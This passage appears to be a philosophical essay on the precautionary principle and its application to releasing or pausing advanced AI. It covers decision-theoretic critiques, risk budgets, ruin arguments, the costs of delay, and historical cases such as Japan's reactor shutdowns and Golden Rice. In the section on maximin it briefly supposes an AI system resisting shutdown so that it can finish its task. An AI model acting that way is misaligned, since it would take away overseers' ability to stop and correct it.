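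This example doesn't use dominance, and Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that the contradiction arises without it. He also weakens the trade-offs condition, so that the benefit must at least make up for the extra risk rather than match it exactly. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops the order condition too. He needs only one pair of acts in which the act that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal is still acceptable. The precaution condition rules this out, so the contradiction is immediate. The theorem is nearly trivial in this form, and the remaining question is whether any benefit is ever large enough to justify a substantial increase in catastrophic risk.

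Peterson's other theorem uses a cruder version of precaution, which ranks two acts equally if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of killing a thousand people and a 1% chance of killing a million, while another has a 1% chance of killing a thousand and a 2% chance of killing a million. Both have a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so the crude version ranks them equally, although the first is clearly better. A defender of precaution can avoid this proof by dropping the equal-ranking claim.

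### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the stronger theorem but disputes its conditions. One objection is that these conditions assume a complete list of outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete. Peterson (2017) answered that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that the outcomes have a ranking, which someone with more information could find. Boyer-Kassem mostly accepted this in a second paper, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

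He also objects that the precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team can try to stop a leak at a nuclear plant in two ways. If one method has a single fatal scenario with a probability of 5%, and the other has eight with a probability of about 2% each, Peterson's condition favours the second method because 2% is less than 5%. But the second method has about a 16% chance of killing the team.

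Peterson replied that merging the eight scenarios gives a better description of the problem. Boyer-Kassem answered that Peterson had not explained why it was better, and that it is unclear what to merge when the scenarios are not identical. Stefánsson avoids this difficulty by applying the condition only where each act has a single fatal outcome. The contradiction arises even in those simple cases, which is a problem for a general principle. The problem is still a useful warning for AI developers. A team that divides the danger from a model into 20 separate routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.1%, might dismiss every one as negligible, though together they come to about 2%.

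The disagreement is mainly about trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem argues that the point of calling some outcomes fatal is that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. Anyone who accepts precaution in this sense has already rejected the trade-offs condition, so violating it is not a problem for them. For Boyer-Kassem, the theorem only shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis. Peterson conceded that the idea behind the condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle", but he still considers precaution incoherent as a decision rule.

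Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one version of this view, in which decision-makers give more weight to evidence of serious harm than to evidence of safety, and then decide in the usual way. A developer who weighs the evidence this way might raise a risk estimate from 0.5% to 2%. That is above the 1% threshold in the earlier example, so the developer would hold the model back on expected-value grounds. Critics object that this way of weighing evidence distorts people's beliefs.

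### What a defender has to give up

Giving up transitivity leaves a person open to exploitation. A developer with version C would pay to swap it for A, because the precaution condition ranks A higher. The developer would then accept B for A, and C for B, and end up with C again but less money.

Refusing all trade-offs is consistent but extreme. Stefánsson points out that AI research plausibly raises the chance of a catastrophe by more than a negligible amount, yet most people who know this support it because it could reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis. Someone who rejected every such trade-off would have to oppose the research however large its benefits were.

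The philosopher Daniel Steel, a prominent defender of precaution as a decision rule, wants to avoid this extreme. He objects only to an exact balance. If a regulator knows only that there is "some evidence" of a catastrophe, nobody can say how much more evidence would exactly cancel an improvement from a good result to an excellent one. But Stefánsson's proof doesn't depend on an exact balance. According to Stefánsson, Steel accepts that the precaution condition follows from his own view, and takes the result to show which standard principles he must reject.

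Steel limits precaution with two requirements, consistency and proportionality. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Proportionality means that the precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is. Proportionality includes consistency and a preference for the precaution with the fewest harmful side effects.

Suppose a government's version of the precautionary principle requires severe restrictions on any activity that could, in a scientifically plausible way, cause a catastrophe, and the government uses it to ban advanced AI. If the ban could also plausibly lead to a catastrophe, perhaps by leaving AI development to a less careful country, it fails the consistency test. The government could then choose another precaution, such as compulsory testing, or demand stronger evidence before any danger counts. If testing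 and a ban would both pass and reduce the danger equally, proportionality favours testing. These requirements make the principle more usable, though officials can still adjust the standard of evidence until the principle gives the answer they want.

Stewart suggests weakening precaution itself. His rule starts from a range of reasonable probability estimates instead of a single one. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one of those estimates. Of these, she picks the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

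Suppose the two developers' estimates from the earlier example, 0.1% and 10%, both count as reasonable. Releasing is best on the low estimate and holding is best on the high one, so both options pass the first step, and the second step selects holding. If the estimates run only from 0.1% to 0.5%, releasing is best on all of them, so the developer releases.

The result depends heavily on whose estimates count as reasonable. Adding one expert who says 2% to the group whose estimates range from 0.1% to 0.5% changes the decision from release to holding. The rule also gives precaution no role when everyone agrees. If a safe release gained 200 and all the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the developer would release. Someone who finds that unacceptable might prefer a proposal by Paul Bartha and colleagues, which reverses the order by avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected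 value.

On balance, the unconditional form of precaution is the best thing to give up, because the alternatives are to risk exploitation or to refuse every trade-off. A heuristic also doesn't have to satisfy every condition in every case, and someone who uses a cautious rule for a single decision may never run into Peterson's contradiction. However, a developer who releases a slightly riskier and more useful model every few months is following the path from A to C.

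### When maximin makes sense

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It ranks options consistently because it ignores likelihoods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example of what is wrong with maximin.

| Option | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |

Suppose option 1 yields 7 in scenario 1 and 6 in scenario 2, while option 2 yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks option 1 because its worst outcome, 6, is better than option 2's worst outcome, 5. It gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If scenario 1 has a probability of 99%, option 2 has an expected value of 14.9 and option 1 has an expected value of 6.99.

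The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to certain situations. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) retells his example of a choice between two gambles. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second if they had no idea of the odds, but the first might be better if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million.

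Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, the decision-maker must care little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and the rejected options must have outcomes that people can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

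The condition on probabilities fits AI catastrophe fairly well, since nobody has a record of past cases. But unreliable probabilities can still be useful. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from "bounded uncertainty", in which people know only that a probability lies within some range. If the threshold for release is 1% and the range is 2% to 20%, expected value favours holding the system back. If the whole range is below 1%, it favours release. Maximin is needed only when the range includes the threshold.

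The condition on gains is much harder to meet. It might hold for a model that writes slightly better advertisements than the last one, but not for a model that could speed up the search for a cancer drug. Sunstein warns that a rule aimed only at the worst case can also eliminate possible "miracles". How much the gains matter also depends on who is deciding, because a dying patient can't wait for the drug as a healthy person can. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as meaning that no gain can outweigh an outcome as bad as the worst case. Human extinction might then meet the condition automatically, but only by assuming that we should refuse trade-offs, which is the point in dispute. A short delay comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban, because it mostly postpones the gains.

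Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but holding a model back may not rule it out. If thieves could steal the unreleased model and cause the same catastrophe, releasing the model and holding it back have equally bad worst cases, so maximin doesn't favor either one.

Requiring threats to be realistic keeps the rule from applying to every threat someone can invent, but the rule also requires that the probabilities be unknown. The decision-maker must therefore know enough to call a threat credible but too little to say how probable it is. The philosopher David Resnik answers that plausibility differs from probability, and that people can judge a hypothesis by its coherence, explanatory power and similarity to known cases. By those criteria, it might be plausible that an AI system would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. Still, a developer who accepts that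 mechanism can think it is far too unlikely to matter, and the criteria for plausibility can't settle whether the developer is right.

A short delay before releasing a powerful model whose immediate benefits are modest can meet Gardiner's conditions if the developer can store the model securely, but a general ban on advanced AI probably cannot. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single such formula can capture precaution, and instead describes a range of practices from navigation.

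### Small steps and large totals

A precautionary rule needs a threshold, because otherwise the tiniest chance of disaster would trigger it. But risks that each fall below the threshold can together exceed it. Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that a precautionary principle can therefore be effective only if it governs decisions over time.

Suppose a regulator allows any release with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and developers make 200 releases with an independent 0.1% chance each. Every release passes easily. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

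1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The total passes 1% at the eleventh release, but that release is no more dangerous than the first.

Kate Vredenburgh applies Thoma's argument to AI. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of extinction, so a decision-maker who considers one system at a time will probably allow it for its benefits. One who considers the whole series will probably call for caution. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which approach to take. Vredenburgh expects politics to settle this and, given how governments have handled climate change, doubts that they will consider the whole series.

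Damage, like probability, can accumulate. Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks gradually run down their reserves and nothing seems wrong until a shock reaches them all. If hospitals, armies and power companies came to depend on connected AI systems, each new system might be harmless by itself but make a general collapse more likely. A regulator could then learn more by testing how the whole network responds to failures than by testing one model at a time.

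Stefánsson shows that the problem affects any rule with a fixed threshold that also allows some trade-offs. Such a rule can approve each of a set of farm chemicals but reject the set, even if the chemicals do not interact. This violates a condition he calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, for example, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should, other things being equal, prefer to live in Boston. To avoid the violation, a regulator would have to consider at once every chemical that anyone might ever submit. With AI, that would mean judging models that nobody has designed yet.

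### A budget for catastrophic risk

One solution is to limit the total risk. Ten releases at 0.1% each would use up a cumulative budget of 1%, and the eleventh would have to wait or reduce its risk. A precise limit also deals with the vagueness of the threshold, which otherwise lets each developer say that one more release makes no difference. Adding up the individual risks is safe even if they are not independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed their sum. For the 200 releases, the sum is 20%, but the true total could be as low as 0.1% if they all shared the same hidden flaw and would fail together.

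Radiation protection works roughly this way. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, and a worker who reaches the limit has to stop. A badge can measure a worker's dose, but there is no comparable way to measure the risk a model adds. If the true risk per release is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the total for 200 releases is about 45%, and if it is about 0.03%, the total is about 6%. A risk budget therefore depends on the estimates that precautionary rules were meant to avoid. A regulator could instead limit the number of frontier releases per year, which is easier to enforce but treats safe and dangerous models alike.

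Past risks create another problem. After ten releases without a catastrophe, a developer can argue that those dangers are over and that the next release carries the same 0.1% chance as the first. If the danger from each model ends soon after its release, the developer is right about future risk. But a regulator who accepts this argument every time will allow all 200 releases. Thoma argues that people who ignore bygone risks will often fail to follow a precautionary principle over time. To keep to the budget, the regulator has to commit to it beforehand and refuse the eleventh release, even though it looks no riskier than the first ten. Developers would also have to share one budget, because otherwise ten companies could each use up their own 1%.

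Expected value doesn't have this difficulty in the same form. With the payoffs from the earlier example, where a catastrophe loses 99, each release is worth +0.9. If a catastrophe ends the series, the 200 releases produce about 181 safe ones on average, and their total value is

181 − 0.18 × 99 ≈ 163

In this calculation, each release has positive expected value. So does the whole series, despite its 18% chance of catastrophe, because the benefits accumulate along with the risk. Someone who finds 18% intolerable should conclude that 99 is too low a value for the loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is more than 999 times as bad as a safe release is good, even the first release has negative expected value.

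In practice, people who use expected value can still frame a decision too narrowly. An analyst who rounds 0.1% down to zero for each of 200 releases leaves out the 18% risk across the series. An error in the method also repeats with each release. If the true risk is 2% per release, a developer whose method always gives 0.1% will approve all 200 and have a 98% chance of causing a catastrophe. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues noted in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002) that too narrow a framing causes trouble for other decision rules too. Expected value gives consistent answers across the series only if the analyst keeps the small probabilities and gets them roughly right.

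### Risks of ruin

Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that precaution should apply only to risks of ruin, meaning harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. They would keep ordinary risk management for local harms. An AI model that misdiagnoses patients at one hospital causes local harm, while one that helps someone release a contagious weapon could cause ruin.

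Taleb and colleagues base their argument on repeated exposure. A gambler can stake everything on a coin toss that triples the money on heads and loses it all on tails. The expected amount grows by half with each toss, so a gambler who maximises it never stops. After ten tosses the average holding is about 58 times the original stake, but 1,023 gamblers in 1,024 have nothing. Similarly, if each release carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 693 releases and 95% after about 3,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that no benefit from a single step justifies a risk that will eventually destroy everything, and that anyone who wants to take such a step must first prove it is safe.

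The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the risk per release doesn't fall fast enough to limit the total. If better safeguards halved the risk with every release, starting from 0.1%, the total would stay below 0.2% however many releases there were. The gambler's problem also comes from counting only money. If being ruined is a large loss in itself, an expected-value calculation that includes that loss can show that the gambler should stop.

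Treating ruin as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to rank options by expected value when they all carry some chance of ruin, because each has an expected value of minus infinity. Bartha's ordering avoids the tie by always ranking the option with the lowest chance of ruin first. But then reducing that chance from 0.1000% to 0.0999% outweighs any benefit, so the ordering still rules out trade-offs.

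People also disagree about which technologies threaten ruin. Taleb and colleagues counted genetically modified crops among them and treated the danger from nuclear power as mostly local. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Taleb and colleagues had already written that a lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks". That is true of every new technology, so it can't help a regulator separate the few that threaten ruin from the rest.

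A rule against ruin also doesn't always favour holding AI back. If releasing a model added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction but helped scientists reduce the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.2 points, a rule that minimises the chance of ruin would require releasing it. To apply the rule, a developer would have to compare two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

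## Does precaution paralyse? The argument and the historical record

Banning one dangerous technology often means relying on another. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) bases his main objection to precaution on this point. He targets the strong version of the principle, which requires regulation even if the evidence of harm is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this rule "leads in no direction at all" because regulating, not regulating, and every compromise in between all create risks, so the rule forbids all of them.

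### Risks on both sides

Nuclear power is one of his clearest examples. A reactor might melt down, so the precautionary principle seems to call for a ban. But a country that bans reactors will probably burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the principle also counts against the ban. Similarly, a regulator who demands years of testing for new drugs protects some patients from bad drugs but lets others die waiting for good ones, a problem known as drug lag.

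In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Sunstein puts the cost at more than $200 million a year and the benefit at 5 to 112 lives saved, so each life saved would cost between about $1.8 million and at least $40 million. The strong precautionary principle requires the tighter limit in either case. Sunstein adds that large expenditures also harm health, so the cost matters even to someone who cares only about health.

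Sunstein argues that so many people find a self-defeating rule useful because they overlook some of the risks, and the rule then steers them away from the ones they notice. People feel losses more strongly than missed gains, so a patient harmed by a new drug matters more to them than one the drug might have cured. They tend to see nature as benign and new technology as the threat. They worry more about plane crashes than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily, and they think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. Most often, in his view, they look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it.

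These biases don't always favour restriction, though. A catastrophe that has never happened is hard to bring to mind, so people might underestimate the risk of one from AI.

Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, objects to putting the whole burden of proof on one side. Suppose early studies suggest that pesticide A has a 90% chance of causing cancer and pesticide B a 40% chance. A regulator who assumes the worst about both will spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik also imagines a paper mill that bleaches with chlorine, which produces the potent carcinogen dioxin, and an equally cheap new replacement that nobody has studied. Assuming the worst about the replacement keeps the mill using chlorine, although the new chemical would very probably be less harmful.

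Tomasik would use expected values instead, and Sunstein similarly recommends balancing costs against benefits in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005). But Tomasik thinks expected value itself favours great caution with unprecedented technologies. If such a technology works, people can have it for billions of years, so they lose little by going slowly.

Both objections apply to a rule that treats all possible harms alike. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if a developer releases a model and 0.5% if the developer holds it back. The strong principle, read literally, forbids both options. A developer who is allowed to compare the two chances, and who has little to gain from the release, holds the model back. This avoids paralysis, but someone has to rank the risks, which makes the rule somewhat less simple.

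In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the legal scholar Noah Sachs defends strong precaution on different grounds. He treats it as a rule that shifts the burden of proving safety to firms, and thinks it makes clear to them that they must research the risks of what they do. A regulator can apply this rule without contradiction, because the burden falls on whoever introduces a product, and refusing a licence doesn't introduce one. The rule therefore gives a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong, and patients can die waiting for a drug that would have saved them.

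### What a pause in AI would cost

The same harm could arise with AI on a much larger scale. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) weighs these deaths against the possible benefits of delay. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

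If we count only people alive today, lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion of them by one percentage point saves roughly 80 million lives on average. A year's delay leads to at most 60 million deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by a full point, but not if it lowers it by only half a point, which saves 40 million. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, a much smaller reduction is enough to justify delay. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year, so even if superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

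Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily do this, because researchers would start with the easiest safety work, but he is less sure about later decades. Nick Bostrom's timing model, which counts only people alive today, supports less delay. Both conclusions depend on how fast a pause would lower the risk, which nobody has measured. The timing of a pause also matters. One objection listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that safety work may be most useful just before the dangerous systems arrive, which would make an early pause less valuable.

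*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the medical argument altogether. It says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. That is a fair objection to people who speak on patients' behalf, but patients' answers would surely depend on how large the danger was.

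A cautious developer or country may also lose ground to a careless one. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that would each prefer to lead the world that follows.

| Who builds superintelligence | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Your country, in a rush | 50% |
| The rival, in a rush | 60% |
| Neither rushes | 10% |

If the rival will rush anyway, your country does better by getting there first, since that lowers the risk and gives it the lead if people survive. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Suppose a future led by your country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which neither country rushed is worth v. Rushing is then worth 0.5 and holding back 0.9v, so holding back is better if v is above about 0.56.

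Each country therefore does best by copying what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by rushing no matter what the other does. But a government that assumes its rival will race may cause the race, and a rival that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

Even a pause that everyone accepts gets harder to maintain over time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, or speed up if AI systems did the research.

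Governments can watch chip factories and data centres fairly easily, but finding every hidden research project would take surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". Carlsmith worries mainly that an international pause would concentrate power in one project or country, or give authoritarian governments time to catch up. Sunstein accuses supporters of precaution of missing side effects of this kind.

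The remaining worry is that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget a technology that promises so much. She compares the worry to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

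Some past pauses ended within a few years, but others lasted much longer. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the work resumed under US government guidelines two years later. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the ban in 2017. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and more than a decade later fewer than half of the country's 54 reactors had restarted. These cases are weak tests of wolajacy's argument, which is about investors losing interest rather than governments withholding permission.

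Grace also claims more broadly that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. This is right if rules would substantially lower a substantial risk. In the release example, however, a rule that gives up a gain of 1 to lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point prevents an average loss of only about 0.5, even though the catastrophe is 99 times as large as the gain. Carlsmith similarly criticises advocates who support a pause at a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly the pause would reduce that risk.

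### The doomed climber

Safety measures could also make things worse by delaying failure. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop the fall, so if she gets it she will die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI safety measures may have the same effect. The measures increase the expected damage if a serious failure is certain, if a more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, and if the measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

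For example, suppose the damage an AI system could do starts at 1 and doubles every year. Without a safety measure, the system fails after two years and does damage of 4. With the measure, it fails after five years and does damage of 32. If the system is still certain to fail, the measure does harm. But if the measure cuts the chance of it ever failing to less than one in eight, the expected damage falls below 4 and the measure is worth having.

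Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Preventing harm takes precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power causes damage. And even if safety usually keeps ahead of danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a failure is nearly certain, especially since Cappelen and colleagues count only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

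Judging a policy by its first failure can also mislead. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They agree that you should save it, but reply that nobody can be so sure of the whole sequence with AI.

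The argument hardly affects a rule of holding dangerous models back, because that rule limits how powerful AI becomes and so how much damage a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their reasoning might even support a ban on some kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware. The argument is a bigger problem for partial precautions. Safety tests that catch small faults but miss large ones could give a developer the confidence to build a much more dangerous model.

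### Waiting and watching

Regulators also have options between a ban and full approval. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models the decision as a problem of detection, much like looking for a tumour on a scan. Tests give each technology a score that averages 0 if it is safe and d if it is dangerous, with random variation around both (a standard deviation of 1). The better the tests separate safe technologies from dangerous ones, the larger d is. To keep expected costs as low as possible, the regulator should restrict any technology that scores above

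cutoff = d/2 + ln(R)/d

where R is the expected cost of false alarms divided by the expected cost of missed dangers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed danger costs 99. R is then (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 99), or about 0.09.

| Quality of the tests (d) | Cutoff | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 3% | 0.2% |
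| 3 | 0.7 | 76% | 1% |

With the weaker tests, nearly every model fails, so the regulator might as well restrict them all immediately. With the better tests, three-quarters of the safe models pass and testing is clearly worthwhile. Kaivanto calls immediate restriction a red light, immediate approval a green light, and waiting and monitoring an amber light. Red is best when R is very small, green when it is very large, and amber in between.

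If the tests are useless, the amber range disappears. The light is then red for any R below 1 and green for any R above 1. Kaivanto suggests this can happen when the public stops trusting scientists. People who disagree slightly about the costs may then demand opposite policies, with no evidence that both sides accept.

One way to wait and monitor is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries a product for a limited time, often six months, under a regulator's supervision. The trial involves few people, so a missed danger does less harm and R moves up into the amber range. Kaivanto cites a 2024 count of 142 open sandboxes worldwide but notes that none cover general-purpose AI models. Sandboxes suit particular uses of these models, such as a diagnostic tool that can be tried safely on one hospital ward. They suit the models themselves less well, because a model that can help design a biological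 weapon may be dangerous even with a single user.

Sunstein accepts this kind of graduated precaution. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence controls. Carlsmith also prefers setting standards for each new level of AI capability over a single long pause. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding over-regulation of AI in the short term while the government builds its ability to respond later. All three approaches depend on a warning arriving before the catastrophe and someone acting on it.

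### Early warnings and false alarms

Governments have often failed to act on warnings. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last types of asbestos until 1999. According to a Dutch estimate in the collection, the Netherlands' delay from 1965 to 1993 harmed about 34,000 people and cost about €19 billion. Even Sunstein cites the collection as evidence that governments responded too slowly to real risks.

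Nearly all the cases the editors chose were hazards already known to be real, so the collection shows that delay can do great harm, but not how often a warning justifies action. Suppose that scientists issue 1,000 warnings, 50 of them correct, and governments ignore them all. Someone who later studies the disasters will find 50 ignored warnings that were right and none that were wrong, although a government that had acted on every warning would have been wrong 95% of the time.

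Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this gap in the agency's second volume, in 2013. They searched the literature for cases that critics had called false alarms and found 88. For each, they checked whether a regulator had taken precautionary action against something that later proved safe. Only four cases met this test: the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of American corn. In most of the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, or no regulator had acted. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

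False alarms can still do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

The 88 cases are accusations by critics rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate. The count could also be too low, because a restriction often prevents people from collecting the evidence that would show it was unnecessary, so some false alarms will stay in the "still in dispute" group forever. Hansen and Tickner also separately categorize cases where a rule reduced one risk but increased another, and those are the cases Sunstein is most concerned about. But critics had good reason to pick their strongest examples, and most of those examples failed. The count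 is good evidence that people exaggerate how often regulators restrict harmless things, but weak evidence about the side effects of restricting harmful ones.

### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, by up to 38%. In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to study changes in electricity use and winter deaths. They found that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that more of them died in very cold weather.

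They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600. By comparison, earlier studies had projected about 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and counted 1,232 from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

The shutdown was meant to prevent the next accident, so comparing its death toll with that of the last one doesn't settle whether it was a mistake. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, it would have had to avert more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years, which is very unlikely. If the next accident could have killed 100,000 people, a 4.6% chance of it over those four years would have been enough to offset the deaths from the shutdown. That chance also seems much too high, but people disagree about such estimates. The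 figure of 4,600 deaths from the shutdown leaves out those from the extra air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse.

Germany closed roughly half its nuclear capacity in 2011 and its last reactors in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how the plants would have run without the 2011 closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In 2019 they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of some 1,100 extra deaths annually from air pollution. In the published version they lowered the figure to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still more than their estimates of what Germany saved by avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

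In 2019, Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato reached a larger figure by calculating how many deaths from air pollution Japan and Germany could have prevented if they had cut coal and gas instead of nuclear power. They estimated about 28,000 between 2011 and 2017. Their estimate assumes the best alternative, which the two countries might not have chosen. Defenders of the German decision argue that the nuclear exit strengthened support for wind and solar power, a benefit that neither calculation includes. Even so, the evidence that closing working reactors caused deaths is fairly strong, because the harm from burning coal is large and well understood.

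### The delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Researchers announced the rice in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

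In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. Using an option-value model, they calculated that the perceived dangers must have amounted to about $199 million a year to justify India's wait.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s, which Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover dispute. The first version produced little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much did not appear until 2005. A leading strain then gave poor yields in field trials, so breeders had to switch to another. Stone and Glover blame much of the delay on plant breeding rather than on regulators or activists. Strict rules on field trials may have slowed the breeding too, so the two causes are hard to separate. Governments also had other ways to reduce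 vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, the rate among young children fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice. The rice would probably still have saved lives, but far fewer than one would estimate by blaming the whole delay on precaution.

### Where caution paid

Caution has worked best where people had a good substitute. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans, might destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The ban cost little because manufacturers could use other propellants. In 1960 the US drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. American patients had other sedatives. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children,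 most of them outside the United States.

Substitutes can bring new problems. Refiners added the chemical MTBE to petrol partly to replace lead, and it later contaminated groundwater. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators strongly warm the climate. Lead and CFCs were still harmful enough to be worth replacing. But closing nuclear reactors led to more coal burning, which was worse than the nuclear power it replaced. Without Golden Rice, people who had no other source of vitamin A were left deficient.

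How long the caution lasts also matters. Pausing certain DNA experiments for two years did little harm to biology and gave researchers time to agree on safeguards. Golden Rice went unused for two decades while children continued to go without vitamin A. These cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they are useful for identifying what to look for but not for estimating how often caution is worthwhile.

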